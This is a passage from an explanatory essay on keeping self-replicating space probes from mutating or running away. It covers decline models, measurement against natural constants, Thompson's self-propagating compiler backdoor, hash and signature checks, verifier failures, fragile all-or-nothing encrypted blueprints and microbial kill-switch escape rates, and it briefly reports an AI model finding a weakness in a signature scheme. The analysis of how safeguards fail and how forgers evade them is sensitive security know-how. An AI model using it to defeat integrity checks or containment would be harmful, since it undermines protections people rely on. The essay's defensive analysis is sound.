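Kowald applies Orgel's idea to probes, where the result would be *fabrication-error collapse*, the same kind of decline with the blueprint intact. He calls his calculation a toy model. Let *S*(*n*) be how well a probe of generation *n* functions, as a fraction of the original. Each generation keeps a fraction *q* of its parent's function, so

*S*(*n*) = *q*^*n*

A worse probe takes longer to build, and below a critical level *S_d* nothing can be built at all. The building time is

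*T*(*n*) = *k*/(*S*(*n*) − *S_d*)

where *k* sets the overall speed. Kowald chooses *q* = 0.95, *S_d* = 0.1 and *k* = 425, which makes the first building time 500 years. His star spacing and flight time are the same as in the reference case. The table follows from his formulas.

| Generation | Function remaining | Building time (years) | Distance from home (light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 | 5 |
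| 10 | 60% | 850 | 50 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 | 100 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,700 | 150 |
| 40 | 12.9% | 14,900 | 200 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 | 220 |
| 45 | 9.9% | Replication fails | 225, never reached |

The probes take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100. Without the decline, they would have reached 225 light years after 45,000 years.

The limit of 225 light years depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent loss per generation, which Kowald assumes for illustration. The number of generations before collapse is roughly 2.3/(1 − *q*). A loss of 1 per cent would allow 229 generations and a range of more than 1,100 light years. A loss of 0.01 per cent would allow about 23,000 generations, enough to cross the galaxy's disc in the reference case. The model predicts eventual collapse for every *q* below 1, but a fleet with a low enough loss could spread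 across the galaxy first.

The formula also leaves out any process that restores accuracy. Suppose that quality control recovers a tenth of the function a daughter would otherwise lack compared with the original design. With Kowald's other numbers unchanged, function would settle at 69 per cent and building time at about 720 years, and the expansion would never stop. Kowald accepts that engineers could in principle build probes that settle at a stable error level, as cells do, and says that his toy model only illustrates what happens if they don't.

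### Would designers choose probes that decline?

Kowald therefore argues that the solar system is empty of probes because nobody would pay for ones that could replicate forever. Exploring nearby stars offers scientific discoveries and early warning of military threats, but these benefits shrink with distance. A probe would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, even if nothing deteriorated. Few sponsors would care about a result that far off, since Kowald puts the maximum lifespan of long-lived animals at 100 to 200 years and the average for people who had abolished ageing at about 1,000.

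He then argues that designers in a hurry would accept lower accuracy. A probe cannot build a working daughter if accuracy is too low, but very high accuracy means spending time rejecting parts and needing extra machinery for inspection, so building is fastest at some level in between. Kowald places that level below the accuracy needed for a stable lineage, and expects designers to choose either that level or a slightly higher one that still leads to collapse.

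He draws this curve without measurements and does not establish where the stable region begins. If lineages became stable at an accuracy below the one that minimised building time, impatient designers would get stable probes without aiming for stability. The argument also has to hold for every civilisation, since a single one that wanted to explore the whole galaxy could fill it. It also assumes that the sponsors are living things with limited lifespans, unlike the long-lived machine institutions that Forethought describes.

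A planned collapse would not reliably contain a runaway variant either. If a variant with a broken shut-off arose in the tenth generation, its lineage would have 34 generations left on Kowald's figures. If the probes doubled each generation and found enough material, the lineage could grow to about 17 billion probes in that time.

### Measuring against nature instead of the parent

A probe can keep inherited errors from accumulating by measuring its parts against something its parent did not make. Until 2019, the kilogram was the mass of a particular metal cylinder near Paris, and over a century its official copies drifted from it by around 50 micrograms. Gauges copied from parent to offspring would drift too. If each copy added a random error of about a micrometre, the gauges would typically be off by about 140 micrometres after 20,000 generations.

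Modern standards avoid this by using constants of nature. A second is 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation from a particular transition in caesium atoms, and a metre is the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Caesium behaves the same at every star, so a probe that built an atomic clock and a laser could recreate the metre without copying its parent's ruler. The error would start again from a micrometre in each generation instead of accumulating. A faulty tool could still produce a faulty clock, so the probe would need to compare instruments made in different ways. It could also check its lengths against the spacing of atoms in a silicon crystal.

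Tools can also make things more accurate than themselves, so a machine need not build worse machines. Engineers can make flat metal plates without starting from a flat one, by grinding three plates against one another in alternating pairs. Two plates can fit together if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can fit in every pairing only if all are flat.

Accurate measurement then lets the probe compare each product with the blueprint and reject failures. If a lever arm differs from the length in the blueprint by more than the tolerance, the probe scraps it. If inspection misses one defective arm in 1,000, and each generation's inspection is independent, a defect has at most a one in a million chance of reaching a given granddaughter. A parent whose only lever arm always produced the defect would have to make a sound one in some other way or stop replicating. Scrapping one part in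 20 would mean making only about 5 per cent more parts.

These safeguards fail if the defective tool also makes the instrument that should detect its errors. For example, a lever arm that is too long might assemble a gauge that measures overlong arms as correct. Designers would therefore want to inspect each tool's products with instruments that the tool did not help make.

### Materials and parts the probe cannot make

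A part can have the right dimensions and still be defective. In *What the Comments Taught Me*, a reply to readers, Marinko (2026) points out that a single oxide particle a micrometre across can start a crack in a steel bearing. On Earth, metallurgists work hard to keep such particles out, but in weak gravity the steel and the molten rock may not separate before they solidify. A laser that measured the bearing's diameter would not find the particle, so the probe would have to test bearings under load or examine the steel itself.

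Peter Marinko, a metallurgist with a background in industrial engineering, doubts that probes could make all their own parts to begin with. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, lists four obstacles:

- Concentrating useful elements on Earth relies on gravity, water and air, which an asteroid mostly lacks.
- Extracting metal from its ore takes a furnace with a heat-resistant lining, and making the lining takes a furnace.
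- The classic studies of self-replication assumed that a system could make 90 to 96 per cent of its own components, but the rest includes semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and wire insulation.
- Engineers have almost no experience of machines that last more than about 50 years, and the equipment for repairing a probe would age too.

*Self replicating probes in SETI* takes the opposite view, arguing that self-replicating machines built from asteroid material are feasible and that the technology is imminent. Marinko accepts that some obstacles are research problems and agrees with a reader's estimate that suitable furnace linings might take a decade or two to develop. He considers semiconductors the hardest part.

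Bearings and sensors are also the parts that accurate measurement depends on. If probes carried them from home, parents couldn't pass on errors from making them, but the supply would limit replication. If each new probe needed one tonne, a stock of 100 tonnes would allow 100 copies in all. Making these parts themselves would free probes from that limit but bring back the risk of inherited error.

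Marinko contrasts this with life, which doesn't need micrometre tolerances because cells can withstand many errors and most offspring fail. He argues that anyone who relaxed the requirements enough for machines to replicate that way would have "lost the ability to say what it will become". Tolerating bad parts would make replication easier, but it would also let more defects be passed on.

### Thompson's compiler

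Software can pass on the same kind of fault with the accuracy of digital copying. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a program that a computer can run. Compilers are programs too, and programmers often use one version to translate the source code of the next.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how a compiler could pass on a malicious change that no longer appeared in its source code. He altered a compiler so that it inserted a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. He also made it insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source code. He could then delete them from the source, and anyone who compiled the clean code with the altered compiler would still get another altered compiler.

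Thompson did this deliberately, but an example in his lecture suggests how it might happen by accident. The compiler's source code defined the new-line character in terms of itself, so the number that represented it appeared only in the compiled program. If radiation changed that number while the compiler was translating its own source, correct source code would go on producing compilers with the wrong number. A probe that stored its programs as source code and compiled them afresh for each daughter could therefore pass on faulty programs even if error correction kept the source code intact.

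David A. Wheeler described a remedy, *diverse double-compiling*, in 2005. It requires a second compiler, written independently, and has three steps:

1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's clean source code.
2. Use the resulting program to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the output, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from the first step will look different from the suspect compiler, because two compilers turn the same source into different instructions. But it should behave the same way, so when it compiles the source, the result should be identical to the suspect compiler. If the two differ, the suspect compiler may contain something absent from its source. The test works only if compiling the same source always gives the same result and the second compiler doesn't contain the same hidden change. It also cannot find mistakes in the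 source code.

A probe could keep a second compiler in its blueprint for this purpose. The probe's factory presents a similar problem, because its constructor turns a description into a machine much as a compiler turns source code into a program. Two factories of different designs could build the same steel lever arm from the same blueprint and compare the results, but only to within the accuracy of their instruments, not bit by bit as with programs.

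### Can selection act on these faults?

Selection can build up a physical defect only if the defect lasts for many generations. If each generation passes on half its parent's deviation, an 8-micrometre deviation shrinks to less than a hundredth of a micrometre in ten generations. Even if each generation passes on 99 per cent, half the deviation is gone after 69 generations, which is too little time for a 3 per cent advantage to spread. Most manufacturing errors would probably fade this way. The defect in Yudkowsky's lever arm would not, because the arm reproduces it reliably, and neither would the backdoor in Thompson's compiler.

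Yudkowsky doubts that lasting defects would matter much either. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, he imagines a tiny machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a variant that needs one fewer carbon atom and takes 999.99999 seconds. The variant's advantage is one part in 100 million. If both kept doubling, the ratio of variants to originals would take 100 million generations to double. Over the 20,000 generations of the reference case, the ratio would rise by about 0.014 per cent.

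That example suits machines that are exact molecular copies of one another, where the smallest defect is a single atom. A probe made of cast and machined parts could vary much more. If a lasting defect cut five years from the 1,000 that each step takes in the reference case, the ratio would double in about 200 generations of free growth. An inspection instrument that passed every part would save the time spent replacing rejects, and if it also passed defective copies of itself, the next generation would inherit the saving. Selection might favour this less thorough inspection as long as the probes still worked.

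A defect that disabled a restraint could matter even without a long period of selection. In Bostrom's example, a mutation in the code broke the shut-off, but a physical defect could do the same. Suppose a faulty test rig passes shut-off switches that are stuck, and also passes new test rigs with the same fault. No descendant's switch would then be reliably tested, and any descendant whose switch was stuck could replicate without limit, even with a perfect blueprint. Such an accident is unlikely, because the fault would have to reproduce itself and leave the rest of the factory working, but error-correcting codes would not make it less likely. Designers could reduce the risk by fitting several switches, each made by different tools and tested by different instruments.

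## Hashes and signatures as tests of a blueprint

A probe can test its blueprint exactly, because each bit either matches the original or doesn't, whereas it can measure its parts only to within some tolerance. Error-correcting codes repair damage to the blueprint, and a test afterwards can catch any errors they miss. If the blueprint fails the test, the probe can request another copy instead of building from it.

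Engineers could use a checksum, a cryptographic hash or a digital signature to test a blueprint. All three guard against random mutation. An intelligent forger is harder to stop, because it can choose which bits to change and may also replace the value the probe checks the blueprint against.

### Testing one blueprint

Suppose a parent copies its 10^12-bit blueprint into a new daughter's memory, and some of the bits arrive wrong.

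The simplest test is a *checksum*. One common type, the 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, treats the file as one large binary number, divides it by a fixed number using a simplified arithmetic, and keeps the remainder. The designers calculate the remainder for the original blueprint before launch, and the daughter probe calculates it for its own copy and compares the two. This always catches a single wrong bit or a single burst of errors up to 32 bits long, but it can miss other patterns. With the most widely used divisor, two wrong bits exactly 4,294,967,295 places apart leave the remainder unchanged. If damage scrambles the whole file, the remainder still matches about once in 4.3 billion cases.

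A cryptographic *hash* mixes the file much more thoroughly, so that changing any one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits. At 100 megabytes a second, the daughter could hash its blueprint in about 20 minutes. A random corruption has a 2^-256 chance (about 10^-77) of giving the right hash. Even if all 10^11 copies in the reference case were corrupted, the expected number to pass would be about 10^-66. This assumes that the function spreads corrupted files evenly over all possible hashes. Nobody has proved that, but it fits everything known about SHA-256.

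False matches are also very unlikely when probes exchange hashes to compare their blueprints. If all 10^11 probes had different blueprints, there would be about 5 × 10^21 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair shared a hash would be about 4 × 10^-56.

A *digital signature* requires two keys, one secret and one public. Before launch, the designers hash the blueprint and use the secret key to calculate a signature from the hash. The daughter hashes its own copy and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash. Cooper's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* says that signatures are used to detect unauthorised changes and to authenticate the signer. A forger who altered the blueprint could calculate a new hash, but could not sign it without the secret key.

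The secret key has to stay at home. If probes carried it, a faulty probe might sign a damaged blueprint, and its daughters would accept that blueprint.

| Test | Expected passes if random damage scrambled all 10^11 copies | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit checksum | About 23 | A simple calculation |
| 256-bit hash | About 10^-66 | A way to replace the stored hash |
| Signature on a 256-bit hash | About 10^-66 | The secret key, or a way to replace the public key |

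### Faults in the test itself

A hash therefore solves the problem of random changes in the file, as long as the test works. But the test depends on a verifier, a stored hash or public key, and a rule that the probe must not build if the test fails. All of these are parts of the probe and can also fail. The blueprint could also change between passing the test and reaching the constructor.

Damage to the stored hash is the least dangerous of these faults, because the daughter would reject a sound blueprint and be unable to replicate. A damaged public key would have the same effect. But a badly designed repair would be dangerous. If a probe replaced a damaged hash with one calculated from its own blueprint, it would certify any errors already in the blueprint.

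Ellery describes a similar weakness in counters that limit how many times a machine can replicate. He models them on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten each time a human cell divides. The cell stops dividing after about 50 rounds, but an enzyme can lengthen the telomeres again, as happens in cancer cells. He concludes that counting mechanisms are "vulnerable to cancerous runaway". Error correction could protect the counter, but Ellery and Eiben point out that this is circular, because one purpose of the counter is to stop replication before copying errors arise.

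A verifier that accepts everything is more dangerous than a damaged hash because the fault has no immediate effect. The parent's blueprint is still sound, so its daughters work normally, but the verifier will also accept any later change to the blueprint.

How easily such a fault becomes heritable depends on where the verifier's program is stored. If the parent runs it directly from the blueprint, a single wrong bit could disable the test and pass to the daughters, because the error is in the program that should detect it. At 10^-17 errors per bit, one copying event in 100,000 introduces a fault. If one in a million of those faults disables the verifier, the expected number of such cases in the reference fleet is one.

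Now suppose the parent's verifier is a separate circuit with its own permanent memory. A wrong bit in the blueprint's description of the verifier doesn't affect that circuit, which rejects the altered file. The fault can reach a working lineage only if the parent's verifier has also failed. If one parent in a million has a failed verifier, independently of the blueprint error, the expected number of cases falls to 10^-6. Other altered blueprints that a failed verifier accepts reach only the daughter, because its own verifier works and rejects them.

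A lineage without a working verifier would lack one layer of protection and depend on the others, including its error-correcting codes.

In a discussion under *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, one reader asked why replicators should encrypt their instructions when a checksum or fast hash would be simpler. Another replied that a machine with a corrupted integrity check might still work, but one with a corrupted decryption routine could not read its instructions. The first reader had assumed that the parent was known to be sound, but conceded that the parent's data might change after it was built.

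### Several verifiers and a shared cause

Designers could fit a probe with *k* verifiers and let it build only if all of them accept the blueprint. If each verifier has a probability *q* of wrongly accepting an altered file, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them accept it is *q*^*k*. If *q* is one in a million, three verifiers would all accept an altered file once in 10^18 cases.

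As with voting circuits, some failures may be shared. If a fraction *β* of each verifier's failures comes from a cause that affects all of them, such as a power surge, the joint failure rate becomes

*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)^*k*

Adding verifiers shrinks the second term but not the first. The table compares independent verifiers with ones that share 1 per cent of their failures.

| Verifiers | Joint failure rate, independent | Joint failure rate, 1% shared | Expected joint failures in 10^11 copying events, 1% shared |
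|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 10^-12 | 10^-8 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10^-18 | 10^-8 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10^-24 | 10^-8 | 1,000 |

Even with a shared cause this small, a third verifier adds almost no protection. The 1,000 joint failures would matter only if the blueprint was also wrong. If one copy in 100,000 is faulty, the expected number of altered blueprints accepted is 0.01. This estimate holds only if verifier failures and blueprint errors are independent, which they would not be if the power surge that disabled the verifiers also corrupted the memory.

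The 1 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for a machine like this. Using different hash functions, circuits and programs should lower it, though perhaps by less than designers hope. In a 1986 paper, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported tests of 27 versions of one program, written separately to the same specification. Different versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain.

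If every verifier must accept the file, a single one stuck on "reject" would make the probe unable to reproduce. A two-out-of-three vote could tolerate one such fault, but would wrongly accept an altered file about three times in a trillion, the same failure rate as for three voting circuits.

A probe can also look for broken verifiers by giving them a deliberately altered blueprint and replacing any that accept it. Suppose a verifier has a 1 per cent chance of becoming stuck on "accept" during a probe's 1,000 years. Testing it every five weeks would reduce the chance that it was stuck at any given moment to less than one in a million. These tests would also expose failures shared by several verifiers, unless the same fault disabled the routine that runs the tests.

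### Checks by daughters and neighbours

Some verifiers could be in other machines. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* suggests testing every new probe and letting it replicate only if it passes. The daughter can also test the blueprint it receives, but this test is only partly independent of the parent's, because the parent built the daughter's verifier. If the parent built it from an altered description, the daughter's test may be worthless.

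A probe at another star is less likely to share a recent fault, so it could check the daughter's blueprint by requesting its hash. But a daughter with a damaged blueprint might simply return the correct hash from storage. So the distant probe could send a random number and request the hash of that number and the blueprint together, which the daughter could compute only from an intact copy. If the probes were 5 light years apart, the exchange would take ten years, a small part of the 500 needed for building. An intelligent forger could keep an intact blueprint for answering such requests and build from another, but random mutation is very unlikely to produce that arrangement.

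Neighbours can be faulty too. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* cites a 1982 proof by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease that, if *f* processors may give arbitrary answers, reliable agreement requires at least 3*f* + 1 processors. By that rule, a group would need at least four probes to tolerate one faulty member. The 1982 paper also showed that unforgeable signatures remove this limit.

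Signatures also solve a problem with voting on blueprints. If five sibling probes inherited the same fault, they would outvote a distant relative with the correct version. A probe that can check signatures can instead request copies from anywhere and keep the one that passes, even if every other copy is wrong.

Checks by neighbouring probes are weakest at the settlement front, where a new probe may have no neighbour except its parent. A neighbour's report of a failed test also has no effect if the probe's rule for responding to failed tests is damaged.

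### Making construction depend on the right data

That rule may be a single instruction to stop if the verifier rejects the blueprint. A fault that skipped the instruction would make all the verifiers useless. Designers could reduce the risk by keeping the constructor off by default and having each verifier control a separate switch in the constructor's power supply.

The probe's designers could also remove the yes-or-no decision, so that there would be no verifier to get stuck on "accept". For example, they could add the hash of the correct blueprint to the constructor's settings and store only the sum in the probe. To build anything, the probe would have to hash its blueprint and subtract that hash from the sum to recover the settings. If one bit of the blueprint had changed, the recovered settings would be useless and the factory would not work.

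This method has a gap, because the recovered settings have to be stored somewhere while the constructor uses them. If a fault left them in permanent memory and the constructor read them from there, the probe could build from an altered blueprint. Encrypting the blueprint itself applies the same idea more thoroughly.

### Forgers and ageing algorithms

A hash does not become less effective against random mutation over time, because mutations are not aimed at its weaknesses. Natural selection also cannot work towards a matching hash in small steps, because a hash that is wrong in one bit fails the check just as one wrong in 100 bits does, but selection could still favour probes with a broken verifier.

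Finding a second file with the same 256-bit hash as an existing blueprint by trial and error should take a forger about 2^256 attempts. A forger who can prepare both files needs only about 2^128, because any two files with the same hash, called a *collision*, will do. The forger could then get a harmless blueprint approved and later substitute the other file. At 10^18 attempts a second, 2^128 attempts would take about 10 trillion years.

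However, cryptanalysts sometimes find shortcuts. Researchers published a collision for the hash function MD5, which dates from 1992, in 2004, and one for SHA-1, which dates from 1995, in 2017. MD5 is therefore unsafe against forgers, but its 128-bit hash would still miss random damage only about once in 3 × 10^38 cases.

Signature schemes can fail suddenly too. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for signatures that resist quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the company's researchers had used an AI model to find a way to weaken it. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry that experts had missed in more than two years of review. The attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest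 test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but Chip.pl's *Eksperci byli w błędzie przez dwa lata* (2026) reports that the changes needed to restore security would have removed HAWK's advantage over competitors. Its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

A probe fleet could not withdraw a scheme so quickly. News of the weakness would take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy's disc, and the probes would have to use the failed scheme to verify the order to replace it.

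A forger often wouldn't need to break the mathematics. Anthropic's model had earlier found flaws caused by programming mistakes in several cryptographic libraries, and a mistake in a probe's verifier would be present in every probe. Someone who captured a probe could also install a new public key or build daughters with no verifier. Signatures are more useful against a forger who can only send messages, such as a false replacement for a damaged blueprint.

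### Quantum computers and current standards

The most widely used signature schemes, RSA and ECDSA, depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Regenscheid (2026) notes that quantum algorithms have a much smaller effect on symmetric cryptography, in which both parties share one key. Hash functions also resist quantum attacks well, since the best known quantum search would still need about 2^128 steps to match a particular 256-bit hash.

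*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out how to replace the vulnerable schemes. NIST will discourage their use after 2030 and disallow it after 2035, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break these schemes, but past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years.

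NIST published two replacement signature standards in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on a hash function, as the tutorial *SLH-DSA* explains. A third standard, based on the FALCON algorithm, was still in development in June 2026, according to NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017).

In the 1970s, Lamport devised a way to produce a signature with a hash function. The signer chooses two secret random numbers for each of the 256 bits in the blueprint's hash, 512 in all, and publishes the hash of each number. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published values. To sign a different blueprint, a forger would need at least one of the numbers the signer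 kept secret. Each set of numbers can safely sign only one file, so SLH-DSA combines a very large number of keys in a structure that can sign many.

Hash-based signatures suit probes because their security depends only on the hash function. Other schemes usually sign a hash too, so they depend on both the hash function and a second mathematical problem. A fleet with one blueprint needs very few signatures, so even Lamport's hash-based scheme could serve, with a 16-kilobyte public key and an 8-kilobyte signature. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a list of publications updated in August 2026, includes a draft that adapts SLH-DSA, another hash-based scheme, for keys that sign only a limited number of files.

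Designers could also require two signatures from unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) reports that NIST compares combining old and new methods to putting two padlocks on one door. If the schemes shared a hash function, however, a weakness in it could defeat both.

### Lost and stolen keys

If the designers lose their secret key, the signature on the original blueprint remains valid, and probes can still check it with the public key. But nobody can sign a correction if the original contains a mistake. If someone steals the key, the thief can sign any blueprint and every working verifier will accept it. Dividing the key among five holders, any three of whom could sign together, would protect against the loss of one share and the theft of another.

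The designers could instead destroy the key after signing the blueprint. This would prevent later theft, but it would also rule out authorised changes for as long as the fleet lasted. If random mutation were their only concern, they could leave out signatures and rely on a hash, which needs no key.

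## Designs in which every mutation is fatal

A verifier stops an altered blueprint only if the probe acts on the verifier's result. Designers could instead accept that errors will sometimes get past every check, and design the probe so that no altered version can reproduce. The mutation need not destroy the probe, which might go on exploring for centuries without producing descendants.

In the formula for the expected number of runaway variants, *N* × *u* × *f*, error correction reduces *u*, the chance of a heritable fault per copy. Fragile design reduces *f*, the fraction of those faults that produce a runaway variant. If *f* were zero, the fleet would still lose some probes to errors, but no error could start a runaway lineage.

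### The case for fragile replicators

The proposal to make every mutation fatal comes from nanotechnology. Participants at a workshop in Monterey, California, drafted the first version of the Foresight Institute's guidelines in February 1999. Under one guideline, designers of any self-replicating device that carries a full description of how it is made should "encrypt it such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint".

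Freitas and Merkle call a replicator inherently safe if it is designed so that it can't survive mutation or evolve, and if it doesn't compete with living things for resources. They expect such machines to be simpler than von Neumann's replicator, which could survive some mutations because he wanted it to grow more complex. The machines would also store a plan of the finished machine instead of a recipe for building it. Changing an early step in a recipe can alter everything that follows, while changing a late step makes a fine adjustment, so mutations in a recipe give selection changes of many sizes to act on. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who considers mechanical replicators brittle and thinks that building one capable of evolution "would be a distinct and challenging goal".

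Yudkowsky offers a reason for this brittleness. Organisms evolved through small mutations, each of which left a working organism, so many of their possible mutants also work. Engineers don't design machines that way, so a random change to a machine is unlikely to produce another that works.

Ordinary brittleness isn't enough, however, because a probe with a broken shut-off still replicates perfectly well. Designers would have to add fragility deliberately.

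Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes a more drastic option, a machine that stores no instructions and can build only while it receives an encrypted broadcast. Such a probe would have no blueprint to mutate, but someone would have to keep transmitting for the 20 million years that settlement takes in the reference case.

### What encryption does to a flipped bit

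The guideline assumes that one wrong bit will scramble the whole file. Most encryption doesn't do this. The most widely used cipher, AES, works on blocks of 128 bits, and the effect of an error depends on how the designers link the blocks:

- If they encrypt each block separately, one wrong bit scrambles its own block and leaves the rest of the blueprint intact.
- If they chain each block to the one before (cipher block chaining), one wrong bit scrambles its own block and flips one bit in the next.
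- If they use the cipher to generate a stream of masking bits (counter mode), one wrong bit in the stored file becomes one wrong bit in the decrypted file.

Counter mode therefore gives no protection against random mutation. With the other two modes, a lineage could survive a mutation if the scrambled block described a shut-off mechanism that replication didn't need.

In 1997 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest described an *all-or-nothing transform*, which makes a file unreadable to anyone missing even one part of it. As a toy example, suppose the blueprint is 1011 0110 0001 and the key is 0101 (binary for 5).

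1. Add 1, 2 and 3 to the key to make a mask for each block: 0110, 0111 and 1000.
2. Combine each block with its mask, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. This gives 1101 0001 1001.
3. Combine those three blocks and the key in the same way, and store the result, 0000, as a fourth block.

To read the file, a probe combines all four stored blocks to recover the key, then removes the masks. Suppose radiation flips the last bit of the first stored block, making it 1100. The probe recovers the key as 0100, makes the wrong masks and reads the blueprint as 1001 0111 1110. The flipped bit has changed six of the blueprint's 12 bits, with at least one in every block.

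In this toy version, two flips at the same position in different blocks would cancel out. A real transform prevents this by using a cipher to make the masks and a hash to hide the key. Any error then changes about half the bits throughout the blueprint. If a million particular bits must be right for a probe to replicate, a random file has a 2^-1,000,000 chance of working.

*Authenticated encryption* is more common. It stores a short tag with the file, and the decryption program releases nothing if the tag doesn't match. This catches almost every error, but unlike the all-or-nothing transform, it relies on the same kind of yes-or-no decision as a verifier. If a fault skipped that decision and the cipher ran in counter mode, a single wrong bit would pass through to the constructor.

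### An isolated peak

An all-or-nothing blueprint is an isolated peak on the fitness landscape of possible blueprints. It has 10^12 neighbours that differ from it by one bit and about 5 × 10^23 that differ by two, and practically all of them are sterile.

Other working designs still exist under the transform. A probe with a broken shut-off, for example, would still replicate if someone encoded its blueprint correctly. But even with the same key, its stored file would differ from the original in one bit of the main text and about 128 of the 256 bits that hide the key. At 10^-17 errors per bit, the chance of those 129 bits all flipping in one copying event is about 10^-2193. The flips can't accumulate over generations either, because a probe with only some of them has no working daughters.

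### Ways around the encryption

A fault in the decryption machinery would normally make a probe sterile, because the probe would recover the wrong key. Errors in the blueprint after decryption are more dangerous. If a bit flips in the decrypted copy while the constructor is using it, the daughter could get a broken shut-off and might build far more probes than it should. But the fault would last only one generation, because the daughter also received the encrypted original, so its own daughters would have working shut-offs.

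A parent might also pass on the decrypted copy. The daughter would try to decrypt it and get noise, unless another fault had removed the decryption step from both the daughter and the blueprint. A lineage with both faults would have an unencrypted blueprint and could accumulate mutations. If each fault had an independent one-in-a-million chance per copying event, the expected number of such cases in the reference fleet would be 0.1. At one in a billion each, it would be 10^-7. Designers could make this less likely by having the probe decrypt each part of the blueprint only when the constructor needs it, so that a complete readable copy never exists.

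Random damage has almost no chance of turning one working blueprint into another, but a change that leaves whole files intact might do so. If a probe carried an older version of its blueprint, a single fault in the program that selects the file could bring that version back. If designers encrypted each section separately, a probe could combine sections from two versions and produce a new design without a single wrong bit. In a 1989 remark that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Merkle advised against including sex in artificial replicators because exchanging genetic material is so important to evolution. Carrying only one blueprint and encrypting it as a unit would prevent such mixing.

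None of this protects against faults outside the blueprint, such as a tool that reproduces its own defect.

### Auditing a design

Yudkowsky asks whether anyone has audited a replicator's design to make sure that it cannot evolve through "a possible space of probable point mutations". For a probe, an audit could begin with the errors that its hardware and software are likely to make:

- single wrong bits and bursts
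- missing, repeated or reordered blocks
- the wrong file
- errors in the decrypted copy
- skipped steps in the copying program

Engineers could rely on the mathematics of the transform for errors in the encrypted file, without testing each case, but they would need simulations for errors in the decrypted copy. Suppose that a million bits specify the copying program and the shut-off, and that simulating one altered probe takes an hour. With 10,000 computers, engineers could test every single-bit error in 100 hours, but testing every pair would take about 5,700 years. They would have to choose which combinations to try, and would learn nothing about the kinds of error they left out.

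### Isolated replicators in Avida

Researchers have looked for isolated peaks with Avida, the software behind the survival-of-the-flattest experiments. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), LaBar, Adami and Hintze generated 3 billion random programs and found 170 that could replicate. They let each evolve ten times, in populations of 3,600, for 1,000 generations. Most more than doubled their fitness. LaBar and colleagues call the roughly 3 per cent that did not "evolutionary sterile", though these programs may still have evolved smaller gains in fitness.

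They also tested whether programs 15 instructions long could evolve the ability to do logical calculations. All 58 random replicators of that length did so in at least one run. A hand-written replicator of the same length did so in only one run out of ten, the poorest result of all. This result fits Yudkowsky's view of engineered designs, although it comes from a single program.

C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested all 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions. Only 914 could replicate, and 20 of those were isolated, meaning that changing any one instruction stopped them from replicating. When C G and colleagues let all 914 evolve with mutations that could also insert or delete instructions, almost all gained fitness. The isolated programs were only 2 per cent of the 914, so this result doesn't show whether they gained fitness too.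 But a program that can't survive the replacement of any instruction may still replicate after one is added, so an audit that covered only flipped bits could miss mutations that a probe would survive.

### Escape rates of engineered microbes

Biologists have built comparable safeguards into bacteria and yeast to stop engineered cells from surviving outside a laboratory or factory. Some make the cell dependent on a chemical that isn't available in nature. Others are kill switches, genetic circuits that kill the cell outside permitted conditions. Researchers measure the *escape frequency*, the share of cells that survive despite the safeguard. The US National Institutes of Health recommends a limit of one in 10^8. *Preparing synthetic biology for the world* calculates that two litres of bacterial culture contain about 10^11 cells, so this limit would allow about 1,000 survivors. The reference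 fleet has about as many copying events as this culture has cells.

The safeguards in the table work in different ways:

- *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* describes bacteria that need the amino acid to make protection against a toxin.
- Hoffmann and Cai (2024), in *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch*, made an essential protein unstable unless the hormone estradiol was present.
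- *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* controls essential genes at two stages with an unnatural amino acid.
- *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut* reports a system of overlapping genes, in which a mutation that breaks the safeguard also kills the cell.
- *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* combines several kinds of dependence in one bacterium. The escape frequency in the table comes from a review, *Programming Next‐Generation Synthetic Biosensors by Genetic Circuit Design*.

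| Safeguard | Escape frequency | Expected escapes in 10^11 cells or divisions |
|---|---|---|
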